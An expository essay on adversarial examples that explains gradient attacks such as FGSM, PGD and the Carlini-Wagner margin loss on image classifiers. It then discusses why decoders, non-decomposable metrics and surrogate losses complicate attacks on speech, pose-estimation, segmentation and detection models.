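# Why gradient attacks on image classifiers need adapting for speech, pose and segmentation models

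## The gradient attack on an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by shifting the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled the panda a gibbon. They found the shift with a gradient attack, which computes how the model's loss responds to each pixel and then moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. Researchers developed this attack for image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes, and variants of it remain the usual test of a classifier's robustness.

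The attacker needs access to the model to compute its gradients. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes a white-box setting, in which the adversary knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label that the attacker chose beforehand.

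The change must also be limited, since otherwise the attacker could swap the panda for a picture of a gibbon. The limit, called the budget and written $\epsilon$, caps the size of the perturbation $\delta$ in some norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, however large the alteration. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. A large budget can also make the attack meaningless. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each one by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

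### From the image to the loss and back

Take a classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat. In the forward pass the network turns the pixel values, layer by layer, into one number per class, the logits $z$. Suppose these are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, here the right one. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total:

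$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.21. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$, so here it equals $-\ln 0.66$, or about 0.42. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it shrinks toward zero.

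During training, backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on each weight, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker holds the weights fixed, carries the same calculation one stage further, to the pixels, and then raises the loss. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is simply the probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class. Chaining this with the logits' own dependence on the image gives the expression that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

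$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

In the example, the coefficients are −0.34 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The loss grows when the cat logit falls or either of the other two rises. It is more sensitive to the dog logit than to the fox logit because the network already assigns dog a higher probability.

| | Cat (correct) | Dog | Fox |
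|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Probability | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gradient of cross-entropy at the logit | −0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gradient of the margin loss at the logit | −1 | 1 | 0 |

(The last row is for a different loss, discussed below.) Suppose increasing one pixel value lowers the cat logit at a rate of 1, raises the dog logit at a rate of 2 and doesn't change the fox logit. Its gradient is 0.34 × 1 + 0.24 × 2, or about 0.83, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. If increasing another pixel value raises the cat, dog and fox logits at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its gradient is about −0.08, so the attacker should darken that pixel.

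### One step, or many

How far should each pixel move? For a small perturbation the loss changes by roughly $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, a sum with one term per pixel value. Under an $L_\infty$ budget each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient. That is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

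$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The two pixels above therefore move by $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, even though one gradient is ten times the other. An $L_2$ budget instead limits the length of the whole perturbation, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce the loss for $t$.

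Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such tiny changes to the number of pixels. If a score depends linearly on $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, a sign step changes it by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the largest change to any one pixel stays at $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Suppose the gap between the cat and dog logits, 1.0 in the example, responds to each value at an average rate of 0.001. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, a sign step aimed at that gap shifts it by about 1.05, which is enough to change the label. Real networks are not linear, but they behave linearly enough for the method to work. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

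A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes it each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted set whenever a step has left it. For an $L_\infty$ budget this just means clipping each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. (The name says descent although the untargeted attack climbs the loss; it amounts to descent on the negative loss.) The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

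The extra steps matter most against networks that resist a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to make it robust and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 255-step scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. PGD may not reach the highest loss within the budget, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. But when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that another gradient search on the same loss would do little better, though it doesn't show whether this loss was the right one to maximize.

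PGD also remains in use. Croce and Hein included two versions of it, with automatic step sizes, in AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers.

### Why the loss is already a stand-in

The attacker wants a wrong label. Classification error measures this directly, as a step function that is 0 when the correct class has the highest logit and 1 otherwise. If the cat logit in the example falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the error stays at 0, but at 0.9, just below the dog logit, it jumps to 1. The gradient of the error is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the attacker cannot use it to find which pixels to change. Cross-entropy rises steadily over the same range, from 0.42 to 0.77 to 0.94. The image attack therefore already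 uses cross-entropy as a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that replaces the score of interest.

Cross-entropy is a good surrogate for the error because each bounds the other. If the answer is correct, the right class has the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1, so its probability exceeds $1/K$ and the cross-entropy is below $\ln K$. Any cross-entropy above $\ln K$ therefore guarantees a wrong answer. If the answer is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the right one, so the right class has at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves both bounds, counting ties as errors. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the values are 6.91 and 0.69. An attacker who can keep raising the loss past $\ln K$ will get an error, whatever the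 network's internal structure.

The budget may run out first, though, and between the two bounds the loss does not determine the label. With three classes, this uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 1.10. In the example, the classifier still answered cat at a loss of 0.77 but answered dog at 0.94. With 1,000 classes the range is much wider, and increasing cross-entropy can lead the attack away from an error that was within reach. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two outputs. One spreads the probability almost evenly over all $K$ classes, with the right class barely ahead, and has a loss near $\ln K$. The other splits it almost equally between two classes, with the wrong one barely ahead, and has a loss near $\ln 2$. If the attacker picks the output with the higher loss, the classifier's answer stays correct. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum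 Game* (2023) works out a case in two dimensions with three classes and a budget of 0.8. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), and it leaves the right class on top. A diagonal perturbation of the same length, about (0.57, 0.57), produces an error, and the attacker finds it by pushing towards one wrong class at a time.

### The margin loss

Pushing towards the nearest wrong class is what the margin loss does. In its untargeted form it is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

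$$L_{\text{margin}}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

For the cat picture this is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. It is negative for every correct answer and zero exactly at the decision boundary, so it has no uncertain range. Fox no longer contributes to the gradient, as the last row of the table shows.

Carlini and Wagner introduced the targeted version for images, and they set up the search differently from PGD. They look for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

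$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The constant $c$ balances the attack's success against the size of the change, and a binary search finds a suitable value. The other constant, $\kappa$, sets how far the target class must lead before a larger lead stops lowering $f$; at $\kappa = 0$, a tie is enough. Carlini and Wagner chose this $f$ after trying seven candidates on MNIST. For randomly chosen targets, and with one way of keeping pixel values in range, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average $L_2$ change of 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin on logits. The same margin computed on the softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. They attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to its uneven slope, which averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half near the closest adversarial example,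 so that no single $c$ suits the whole path.

Very confident networks cause a related problem for PGD. Multiplying all three logits of the example by 1,000 leaves the predicted label the same for every image, but the dog probability becomes $e^{-1000}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Every coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so PGD stops changing the image. A sign step works with a tiny gradient, since it ignores size, but not with an exact zero. The margin loss still has a usable gradient here. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which PGD failed for this reason, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack much more effective.

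Croce and Hein ran PGD with different losses on 43 classifiers trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. In its most effective configuration, PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss, where lower means a stronger attack. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was slightly stronger, leaving 45.8% after twenty steps, compared with 46.8% for the margin loss after thirty. On images, then, the ordinary training loss achieves most of the reduction in accuracy, and a better surrogate lowers it by a few more percentage points on average and by much more on particular models.

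### Transferring an example and carrying over a method

Adversarial examples often fool models other than the one used to make them, which is called transfer. Mądry and colleagues measured it on the same network, keeping the task fixed and varying which model's gradients the attacker used. Seven steps of PGD through the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Examples made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and examples made on a copy trained only on clean images reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

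The attack method may not carry over to another task, even if the attacker has full access to the new model. It needs a differentiable loss whose increase reliably makes the final output worse. Cross-entropy meets this requirement when the output is a single label, as the two bounds support. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) argue in *Houdini* that the usual training losses do not guarantee this for speech recognition, human pose estimation and semantic segmentation, where the outputs are a transcript, a set of body joints and a class for every pixel.

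## Structured outputs, decoders and scores without a useful gradient

Structured prediction means predicting an output made of many linked parts, such as the words of a transcript, the joints of a body or the class of every pixel in an image. *Structured Prediction Theory Based on Factor Graph Complexity* (2016) sets out the usual formal version, in which a function scores every pair of input and candidate output, and the model predicts the candidate with the highest score. A separate loss function measures how much that prediction differs from the right answer. Image classification is the special case in which the output has a single part.

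What changes is the number of candidates. A classifier with 1,000 classes can compute a score for each one. A segmentation model that chooses among 21 classes at every pixel of a 321 by 321 image has $21^{103{,}041}$ possible outputs, a number with more than 136,000 digits. No program can list them, so the network scores the parts, and a decoder assembles the parts into one output. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Cisse and colleagues, the chain is

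$$x \;\longrightarrow\; g(x, \cdot) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat y = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} g(x, y') \;\longrightarrow\; \ell(\hat y, y)$$

Here $g(x, y')$ is the score of candidate $y'$, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all candidates, $\hat y$ is the decoder's choice and $y$ is the correct answer. The task loss $\ell$ compares two finished outputs, so the scores affect it only by determining which candidate the decoder chooses.

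### Speech, pose and segmentation

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network whose input is a waveform of 16,000 samples per second. Preprocessing cuts the waveform into 50 frames per second, and for each frame the network outputs probabilities for 28 symbols (the 26 letters, the space and a blank). The simplest decoder, the greedy decoder, takes the most probable symbol in each frame, merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks, so the frames a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". Many frame sequences produce the same text (the CTC loss used in training sums over all of them), so the most probable sequence may not produce the most probable text. Beam search therefore follows several candidates at once, though it can also miss the most probable text. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) warns that model parameters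 that suit one search algorithm may not suit another, so an attacker has to fool the decoder as well as the network.

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The numerator is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the reference into the transcript, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. *Align With Purpose* (2023) gives the example of "the cat" transcribed as "tha cet". Only two letters are wrong, but the WER is 100%.

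*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two designs for pose models. A direct regression model outputs the coordinates of each joint. A heatmap model outputs a grid of scores for each joint, and a decoder picks the position with the highest score. In the standard set-up in *Integral Human Pose Regression* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), a 64 by 64 grid covers an image of 256 by 256 pixels, so neighbouring grid positions are four image pixels apart. Many systems then shift the chosen position a quarter of a cell towards the second-highest score, as *Heatmap Regression via Randomized Rounding* (2020) describes. This makes the position more precise, but the decoder can still output only a finite number of positions.

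The percentage of correct keypoints counts a joint as correct if it falls close enough to its true position $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{PCKh}@\alpha = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\|\hat p_i - p_i\| < \alpha h\big)$$

$N$ is now the number of joints, $h$ is the size of the person's head, $\alpha$ is usually 0.5, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the head measures 40 pixels, a joint 19 pixels off counts as correct, while joints 21 and 200 pixels off count as equally wrong. The COCO benchmark uses a smoother measure, object keypoint similarity, which gives each joint a value of $\exp(-d^2 / 2s^2k^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the true position, $s$ is the person's size and $k$ is a constant for the type of joint. The benchmark then computes average precision at ten similarity thresholds, so the final score again changes in steps.

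A segmentation model outputs one score per class at every pixel, and the decoder takes the highest score at each pixel separately. The standard measure, as Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko (2017) explain in *The Lovász-Softmax loss*, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their union. In pixel counts, for class $c$ and for the average over $C$ classes, this is

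$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \mathrm{IoU}_c$$

$TP_c$ counts the pixels correctly labelled $c$, $FP_c$ those wrongly labelled $c$, and $FN_c$ those that belong to $c$ but have another label.

### A gradient that is zero almost everywhere

Suppose the winning candidate leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, and no score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance the input moves. Moving the input a distance $r$ can lower the winner's score by at most $Lr$ and raise a rival's by at most $Lr$, so the winner stays ahead as long as $r$ is less than $m/(2L)$. If $m = 1.0$ and $L = 5$, moving the input less than 0.1 in any direction leaves the transcript or label map unchanged.

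The output is constant over that neighbourhood, so the task loss is too, and its gradient is exactly zero. Where two candidates tie, the output can jump, and the gradient does not exist. The task loss is therefore piecewise constant in the input, like the classification error for the picture of the cat.

This argument requires only a finite set of outputs and continuous scores, so it holds for any task loss $\ell$. A smoother loss doesn't help if the decoder before it takes a maximum. For example, replacing PCKh with keypoint similarity leaves the gradient of a heatmap model at zero, because a tiny change to the input still doesn't move the predicted joint. In a direct regression model, the coordinates vary continuously, so keypoint similarity has a usable gradient, but PCKh doesn't because it applies a threshold.

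Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) stress in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* that the difficulty is a derivative that exists but gives no direction. Estimating the slope by trial and error is a poor substitute, because changing one sample at a time takes 16,000 extra runs of the model for one second of audio, and nearly all of those runs would return the same transcript if the changes are tiny.

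Their own solution works for decoders that minimise a linear cost, such as a program that finds the shortest route. They run the decoder once on the costs $w$ and once on costs shifted by $\lambda$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and use

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\big[y(w) - y_\lambda(w)\big]$$

as the gradient. Take two routes with costs 1 and 3, and a loss that charges 1 for using the cheaper route. With $\lambda = 1$ the shifted costs are 2 and 3, the decoder's choice stays the same and the gradient is zero. With $\lambda = 3$ they are 4 and 3, the choice flips and the gradient is $(-1/3, 1/3)$. This correctly indicates that the loss falls if the first route becomes dearer and the second cheaper. A very small $\lambda$ returns the true and useless zero, and in their experiments Vlastelica and colleagues used values of about 10 to 20. The result is a gradient of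 a different function, one that interpolates between the steps.

Speech researchers who want to train directly for WER usually take another route. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, minimise the expected number of word errors,

$$\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, W(y', y)$$

where $W$ is the number of word errors in candidate $y'$. For any given candidate, $W$ is a fixed number, and the gradient passes through the probability beside it. The sum over all texts is too long to compute, so they approximate it with random samples or with a short list of candidates from beam search. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) still treats WER in this way, as a reward attached to each transcript on a finite list.

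### Why mIoU is not a sum over pixels

Much of the theory of structured prediction assumes that the task loss splits into separate terms for the parts of the output. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) calls this assumption classical and gives the Hamming loss, which counts the wrong parts, as a common choice. Unlike mean intersection over union, such a loss penalizes an error by the same amount regardless of the rest of the output.

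Take an image with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and a model that labels 10 of the 100 pixels wrongly:

| | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 road pixels called pedestrian | 80/90 = 0.89 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.69 | 90% |
| 10 pedestrian pixels called road | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.45 | 90% |

An attacker who can flip the labels of only ten pixels in a segmentation does best to erase a pedestrian, but the count of wrong pixels is the same for any other attack that flips ten correct labels.

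mIoU cannot be written as a sum of per-pixel errors with fixed weights. Such weights could account for unequal class sizes, but the effect of an error also depends on the labels at other pixels. In an otherwise perfect map, calling one road pixel "pedestrian" lowers mIoU from 1 to 0.949. If the model has already labelled all ten pedestrian pixels as road, the same mistake lowers it from 0.45 to 0.445, about a tenth as much.

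The score also depends on which pixels are counted. Berman and colleagues distinguish mIoU for each image from mIoU over a whole dataset, and they set the IoU to 1 for a class absent from both the prediction and the truth. If "bicycle" is added as a third class that doesn't occur in the road scene, one road pixel wrongly labelled as bicycle takes the bicycle IoU from 1 to 0 and the image's mIoU from 1 to 0.66. Over a large dataset that contains bicycles, the same pixel makes almost no difference. Attack results on one version of the measure therefore need not match results on the other.

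WER does not split into parts either. Changing "cat" to "cet" adds a word error, but then changing "cet" to "ceg" adds none, because the word is already wrong. In Cisse and colleagues' own formula, PCKh is an average over joints, although they give it as an example of a combinatorial, non-decomposable task loss. It still lacks a gradient, and it doesn't split over the heatmap's cells because the decoder picks only one of them.

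### Three obstacles with different remedies

The lack of a useful gradient cannot by itself explain why an attack would work on a classifier and fail on a speech recogniser, because classification error has no useful gradient either, and a surrogate loss gets around the problem. Descriptions of these attacks usually mention this obstacle first, although it is the least specific to structured prediction.

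The training loss can also be only loosely linked to the task loss, which is a problem even when the gradient is perfect. For a single label with $K$ classes, cross-entropy above $\ln K$ guarantees an error. In segmentation, this holds for each pixel but not for the average over pixels. In an image with 100 pixels and two classes, if one pixel is wrong with a loss of 100 and the others are right with losses near zero, the average is about 1.0. If all 100 are barely wrong, the average is about 0.69. Maximising the average therefore favours the first result, even though 99 pixels are still correct.

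Researchers have measured this loose link between loss and metric mainly in training. Berman and colleagues trained networks to separate one class at a time from the background in Pascal VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs. On the validation images, a network trained on a loss designed to follow IoU had a better IoU than one trained on cross-entropy (80.5% against 77.1%), even though its cross-entropy was 16% higher, which is worse.

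In pose estimation, the gap between the loss and the score depends on the score's distance threshold. The usual loss is a squared error over the cells of the heatmap, and *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) notes that it is defined on the heatmap, not the predicted joints. Sun and colleagues replaced the heatmap's peak with a differentiable weighted average of all positions and added a loss on the joint's location. PCKh@0.5 rose only from 86.8% to 87.3%, but PCKh@0.1 rose from 17.2% to 29.3%. Some of the gain at the strict threshold probably comes from no longer restricting the output to a four-pixel grid, rather than from the change of loss.

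Prabhavalkar and colleagues found that WER could rise as the loss fell, even for a loss that explicitly counts word errors. When they trained with random samples, the expected number of word errors on held-out speech fell by about half, but the WER of the decoded transcripts got worse. For example, suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the correct text, 0.3 to a text with one error and 0.3 to a text with five errors. The expected number of errors is 1.8, and the decoder picks the correct text. If training moves 0.2 from the worst text to the one with a single error, the expected number falls to 1.0, but the decoder now picks the text with one error. Prabhavalkar and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this sort, because beam search concentrates on the most probable texts while random sampling also covers less probable ones.

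With a list of candidates from beam search, the same training did help. It lowered one model's test WER from 8.1% to 7.5%, and from 7.3% to 6.7% when a language model rescored the candidates. The second drop, a relative gain of 8.2%, is the largest reported, so ordinary cross-entropy had already achieved most of what was possible. All these comparisons concern training, where the loss shapes the weights over millions of examples. An attack changes a single input to make the output worse while the weights stay fixed, and the loss may track WER more or less closely in that setting.

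The task loss can also be a poor measure of what the attacker wants. If a system transcribes "test sentence" as "test sentense", the word error rate is 50%, but Carlini and Wagner point out that such a misspelling is of little use to an adversary. They therefore consider only targeted attacks on speech to be of real interest.

The remaining obstacle is that many outputs share one perturbation. If the loss is a sum of terms $L_i$, one for each part of the output, its gradient is the sum of their gradients:

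$$\nabla_x \sum_i L_i = \sum_i \nabla_x L_i$$

Suppose brightening an input pixel raises the loss at one output pixel at a rate of 0.8 and lowers it at another at a rate of 0.7. The combined gradient is only 0.1, although the input pixel strongly affects both. Parts of the output with large gradients can also dominate the sum. This conflict comes from the network and the perturbation budget, so it remains even with a differentiable decoder or a surrogate that matches the task loss perfectly.

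Carlini and Wagner estimate that, for speech, each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, so ten extra characters raise the peak of the perturbation by only about 12%. They also saw that longer original phrases were easier to alter and that the two effects roughly cancelled out, although they could not establish this with statistical confidence.

### Non-differentiable steps inside a pipeline

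Many systems make discrete choices between networks as well as in the final decoder, and these interrupt the gradient. One common design for images with several people first runs a detector that draws a box around each person, then crops and resizes each box and passes it to a pose network. Shah and colleagues call the cropping and resizing step non-differentiable and leave an attack on the whole system to future work. They attacked only the detector, which gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. However, the gradient is only partly blocked. With the boxes held fixed, each value in a crop is a copy or a weighted average of image pixels, so the pose network's gradient can still reach the image, but it omits how a change to the image would move the boxes.

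Object detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for the same object and remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression. *Daedalus* (2019) describes this procedure as discarding every box whose confidence is below a threshold, keeping the most confident of the remaining boxes for a class, and discarding the others that overlap it too much. This selection is discrete, so a small change to the image can alter which boxes survive. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) notes that if an iterative attack perturbs only the boxes selected at one step, the detector may select different ones at the next step and still find the object. The paper therefore attacks a dense set of candidate boxes.

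*Daedalus* instead targets the suppression step. The attack raises the boxes' confidence, shrinks them and pushes their centres apart so that they hardly overlap. Most of them then survive suppression, and the final output fills with false detections. The attacker has to know when suppression discards a box but doesn't need a gradient through that discrete step, because the boxes' confidence, size and position are differentiable and computed before it.

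Audio preprocessing, by contrast, has a useful gradient. DeepSpeech converts the waveform into a mel-frequency cepstrum, a compact description of the frequencies in each frame. Earlier researchers had found it difficult to optimise through this transformation. Carlini and Wagner implemented the whole calculation so that they could differentiate from the loss through the network and the transformation back to the individual audio samples. This was laborious but required no surrogate for the preprocessing.

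To make adversarial audio that survives MP3 compression, Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression in the forward pass but used the gradient of the identity function, as if compression had left the audio unchanged. They concede that individual gradient steps are probably wrong, but the errors average out enough for the attack to succeed, though it needs about 15 dB more distortion. Wiyatno and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that non-differentiable operations make hard to compute exactly. They class these as a form of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker. A cropping step or a decoder can have the same effect even if nobody intended it as a defence.

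## Surrogate losses and what an attacker needs from them

Researchers who train structured models faced the missing gradient before attackers did, because they wanted to adjust a model's weights to improve word error rate or intersection over union. They developed several surrogate losses to use in place of these measures. Cisse and colleagues argue that an attacker should prefer a consistent surrogate, meaning roughly that training on it leads to the best achievable task loss. They expect that an attacker who increases such a surrogate will also increase the task loss.

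To compare the losses, suppose the correct transcript is "the cat" and the model has only two other candidates, "the cap" with a word error rate of 0.5 and "a hat" with a rate of 1. The model scores the three transcripts 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, in that order, so the decoder picks the correct one. Most of the theory assumes such scores are linear, $g(x, y') = w \cdot \phi(x, y')$, where the vector $\phi$ describes how candidate $y'$ fits the input and $w$ holds the learned weights. It also scales the task loss to between 0 and 1.

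### Surrogates for the task loss

The structured hinge loss extends the loss of support vector machines, an older family of classifiers that separate classes by a margin:

$$L_{\text{hinge}}(x, y) = \max_{y'}\big[\ell(y', y) + g(x, y')\big] - g(x, y)$$

The bracket equals 2.0, 2.3 and 1.5 for the three transcripts, so the loss is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero only when the correct output's score leads each rival's by at least that rival's task loss, and "the cap" trails by only 0.2 of the required 0.5. Each training step runs the decoder once to find the output with the highest sum of score and task loss.

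The hinge loss is an upper bound on the task loss. Since the decoder chose $\hat y$, its score is at least that of $y$, and therefore

$$\ell(\hat y, y) \;\le\; \ell(\hat y, y) + g(x, \hat y) - g(x, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{hinge}}(x, y)$$

Keshet (2014) gives this proof in *Optimizing the Measure of Performance* but knows of no guarantee that minimising the bound also minimises the task loss.

Conditional random fields, a family of models that assign a probability to every complete output, use the log loss:

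$$L_{\log}(x, y) = -\ln P(y \mid x) = \ln \sum_{y'} e^{g(x, y')} - g(x, y)$$

The log loss is cross-entropy with whole outputs as the classes, and it equals 0.71 in the example. Computing it doesn't require running the decoder, but it does require a sum over all outputs, which is efficient only if the scores split into small parts. The formula doesn't include the task loss, so the log loss would stay the same if a researcher switched from counting wrong words to counting wrong letters.

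The ramp loss changes one term of the hinge loss, subtracting the score of the decoder's choice instead of the correct output's:

$$L_{\text{ramp}}(x, y) = \max_{y'}\big[\ell(y', y) + g(x, y')\big] - \max_{y'} g(x, y')$$

The ramp loss takes two decoder runs, one with the task loss added and one without. It is also an upper bound on the task loss, and a tighter one than the hinge loss, since it never exceeds the hinge loss or 1. McAllester and Keshet (2011) remark in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss* that tightness alone is a poor reason to choose it, because the tightest upper bound on the task loss is the task loss itself. Multiplying all scores by a growing constant makes the ramp loss converge to the task loss and its gradient disappear.

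The probit loss smooths the steps of the task loss by adding random noise $u$ to the weights and averaging:

$$L_{\text{probit}}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[\ell(\hat y_{w+u}(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\hat y_{w+u}$ is the decoder's output with the noisy weights. With only two candidates, suitably normalised features and a lead of 1.0 for the correct one, the noise reverses the decision in about 16% of draws. A slight fall in the lead raises that percentage slightly, so the loss has a gradient. Estimating the gradient takes a lot of computation. Karmon and Keshet (2015), in *Risk Minimization in Structured Prediction using Orbit Loss*, put it at hundreds to thousands of decoder runs per update. But the probit loss works with any task loss, because the decoder runs as usual and the task loss is needed only to score its output. The hinge and ramp losses need a search over score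 plus task loss, which is usually efficient only if the task loss splits over the parts of the output. Word error rate and intersection over union don't split this way, so researchers have to approximate them.

Direct loss minimisation dispenses with a surrogate formula and estimates the gradient of the expected task loss itself. McAllester, Hazan and Keshet (2010), in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, proved that

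$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y, y)\big] = \lim_{\lambda \to 0} \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x, y_\lambda) - \phi(x, \hat y)\big], \qquad y_\lambda = \arg\max_{y'}\big[g(x, y') + \lambda\, \ell(y', y)\big]$$

Each update runs the decoder twice, once for $\hat y$ and once for $y_\lambda$, an output shifted slightly towards higher task loss. The expectation makes the gradient possible. A tiny change in the weights leaves most outputs unchanged, but if the inputs vary continuously, a small share of them cross a decision boundary, so the average loss changes smoothly.

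An attacker has only one input and does not get this benefit. If $\lambda$ is small enough, both runs return the same output and the estimated gradient is zero, as in the shortest-route example of Vlastelica and colleagues. A larger $\lambda$ gives a direction, but that direction is no longer the gradient of the task loss. Even in training, McAllester and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.1$, selected on held-out recordings. In their task of finding where each speech sound begins in a recording, they placed 86.0% of the boundaries within 10 milliseconds, against 80.0% for an earlier method based on support vector machines. Karmon and Keshet call the method extremely sensitive to the value of $\lambda$.

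### What consistency guarantees

McAllester and Keshet use a strong definition of consistency. Let $w_n$ be the weights that minimise the surrogate on $n$ training examples, with a suitable penalty on large weights. The surrogate is consistent if, for any choice of features,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y_{w_n}(x), y)\big] = \inf_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y_w(x), y)\big]$$

With unlimited data, the learner reaches the lowest expected task loss that any weights allow. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the best possible scoring function for the surrogate also gives the best possible predictions.

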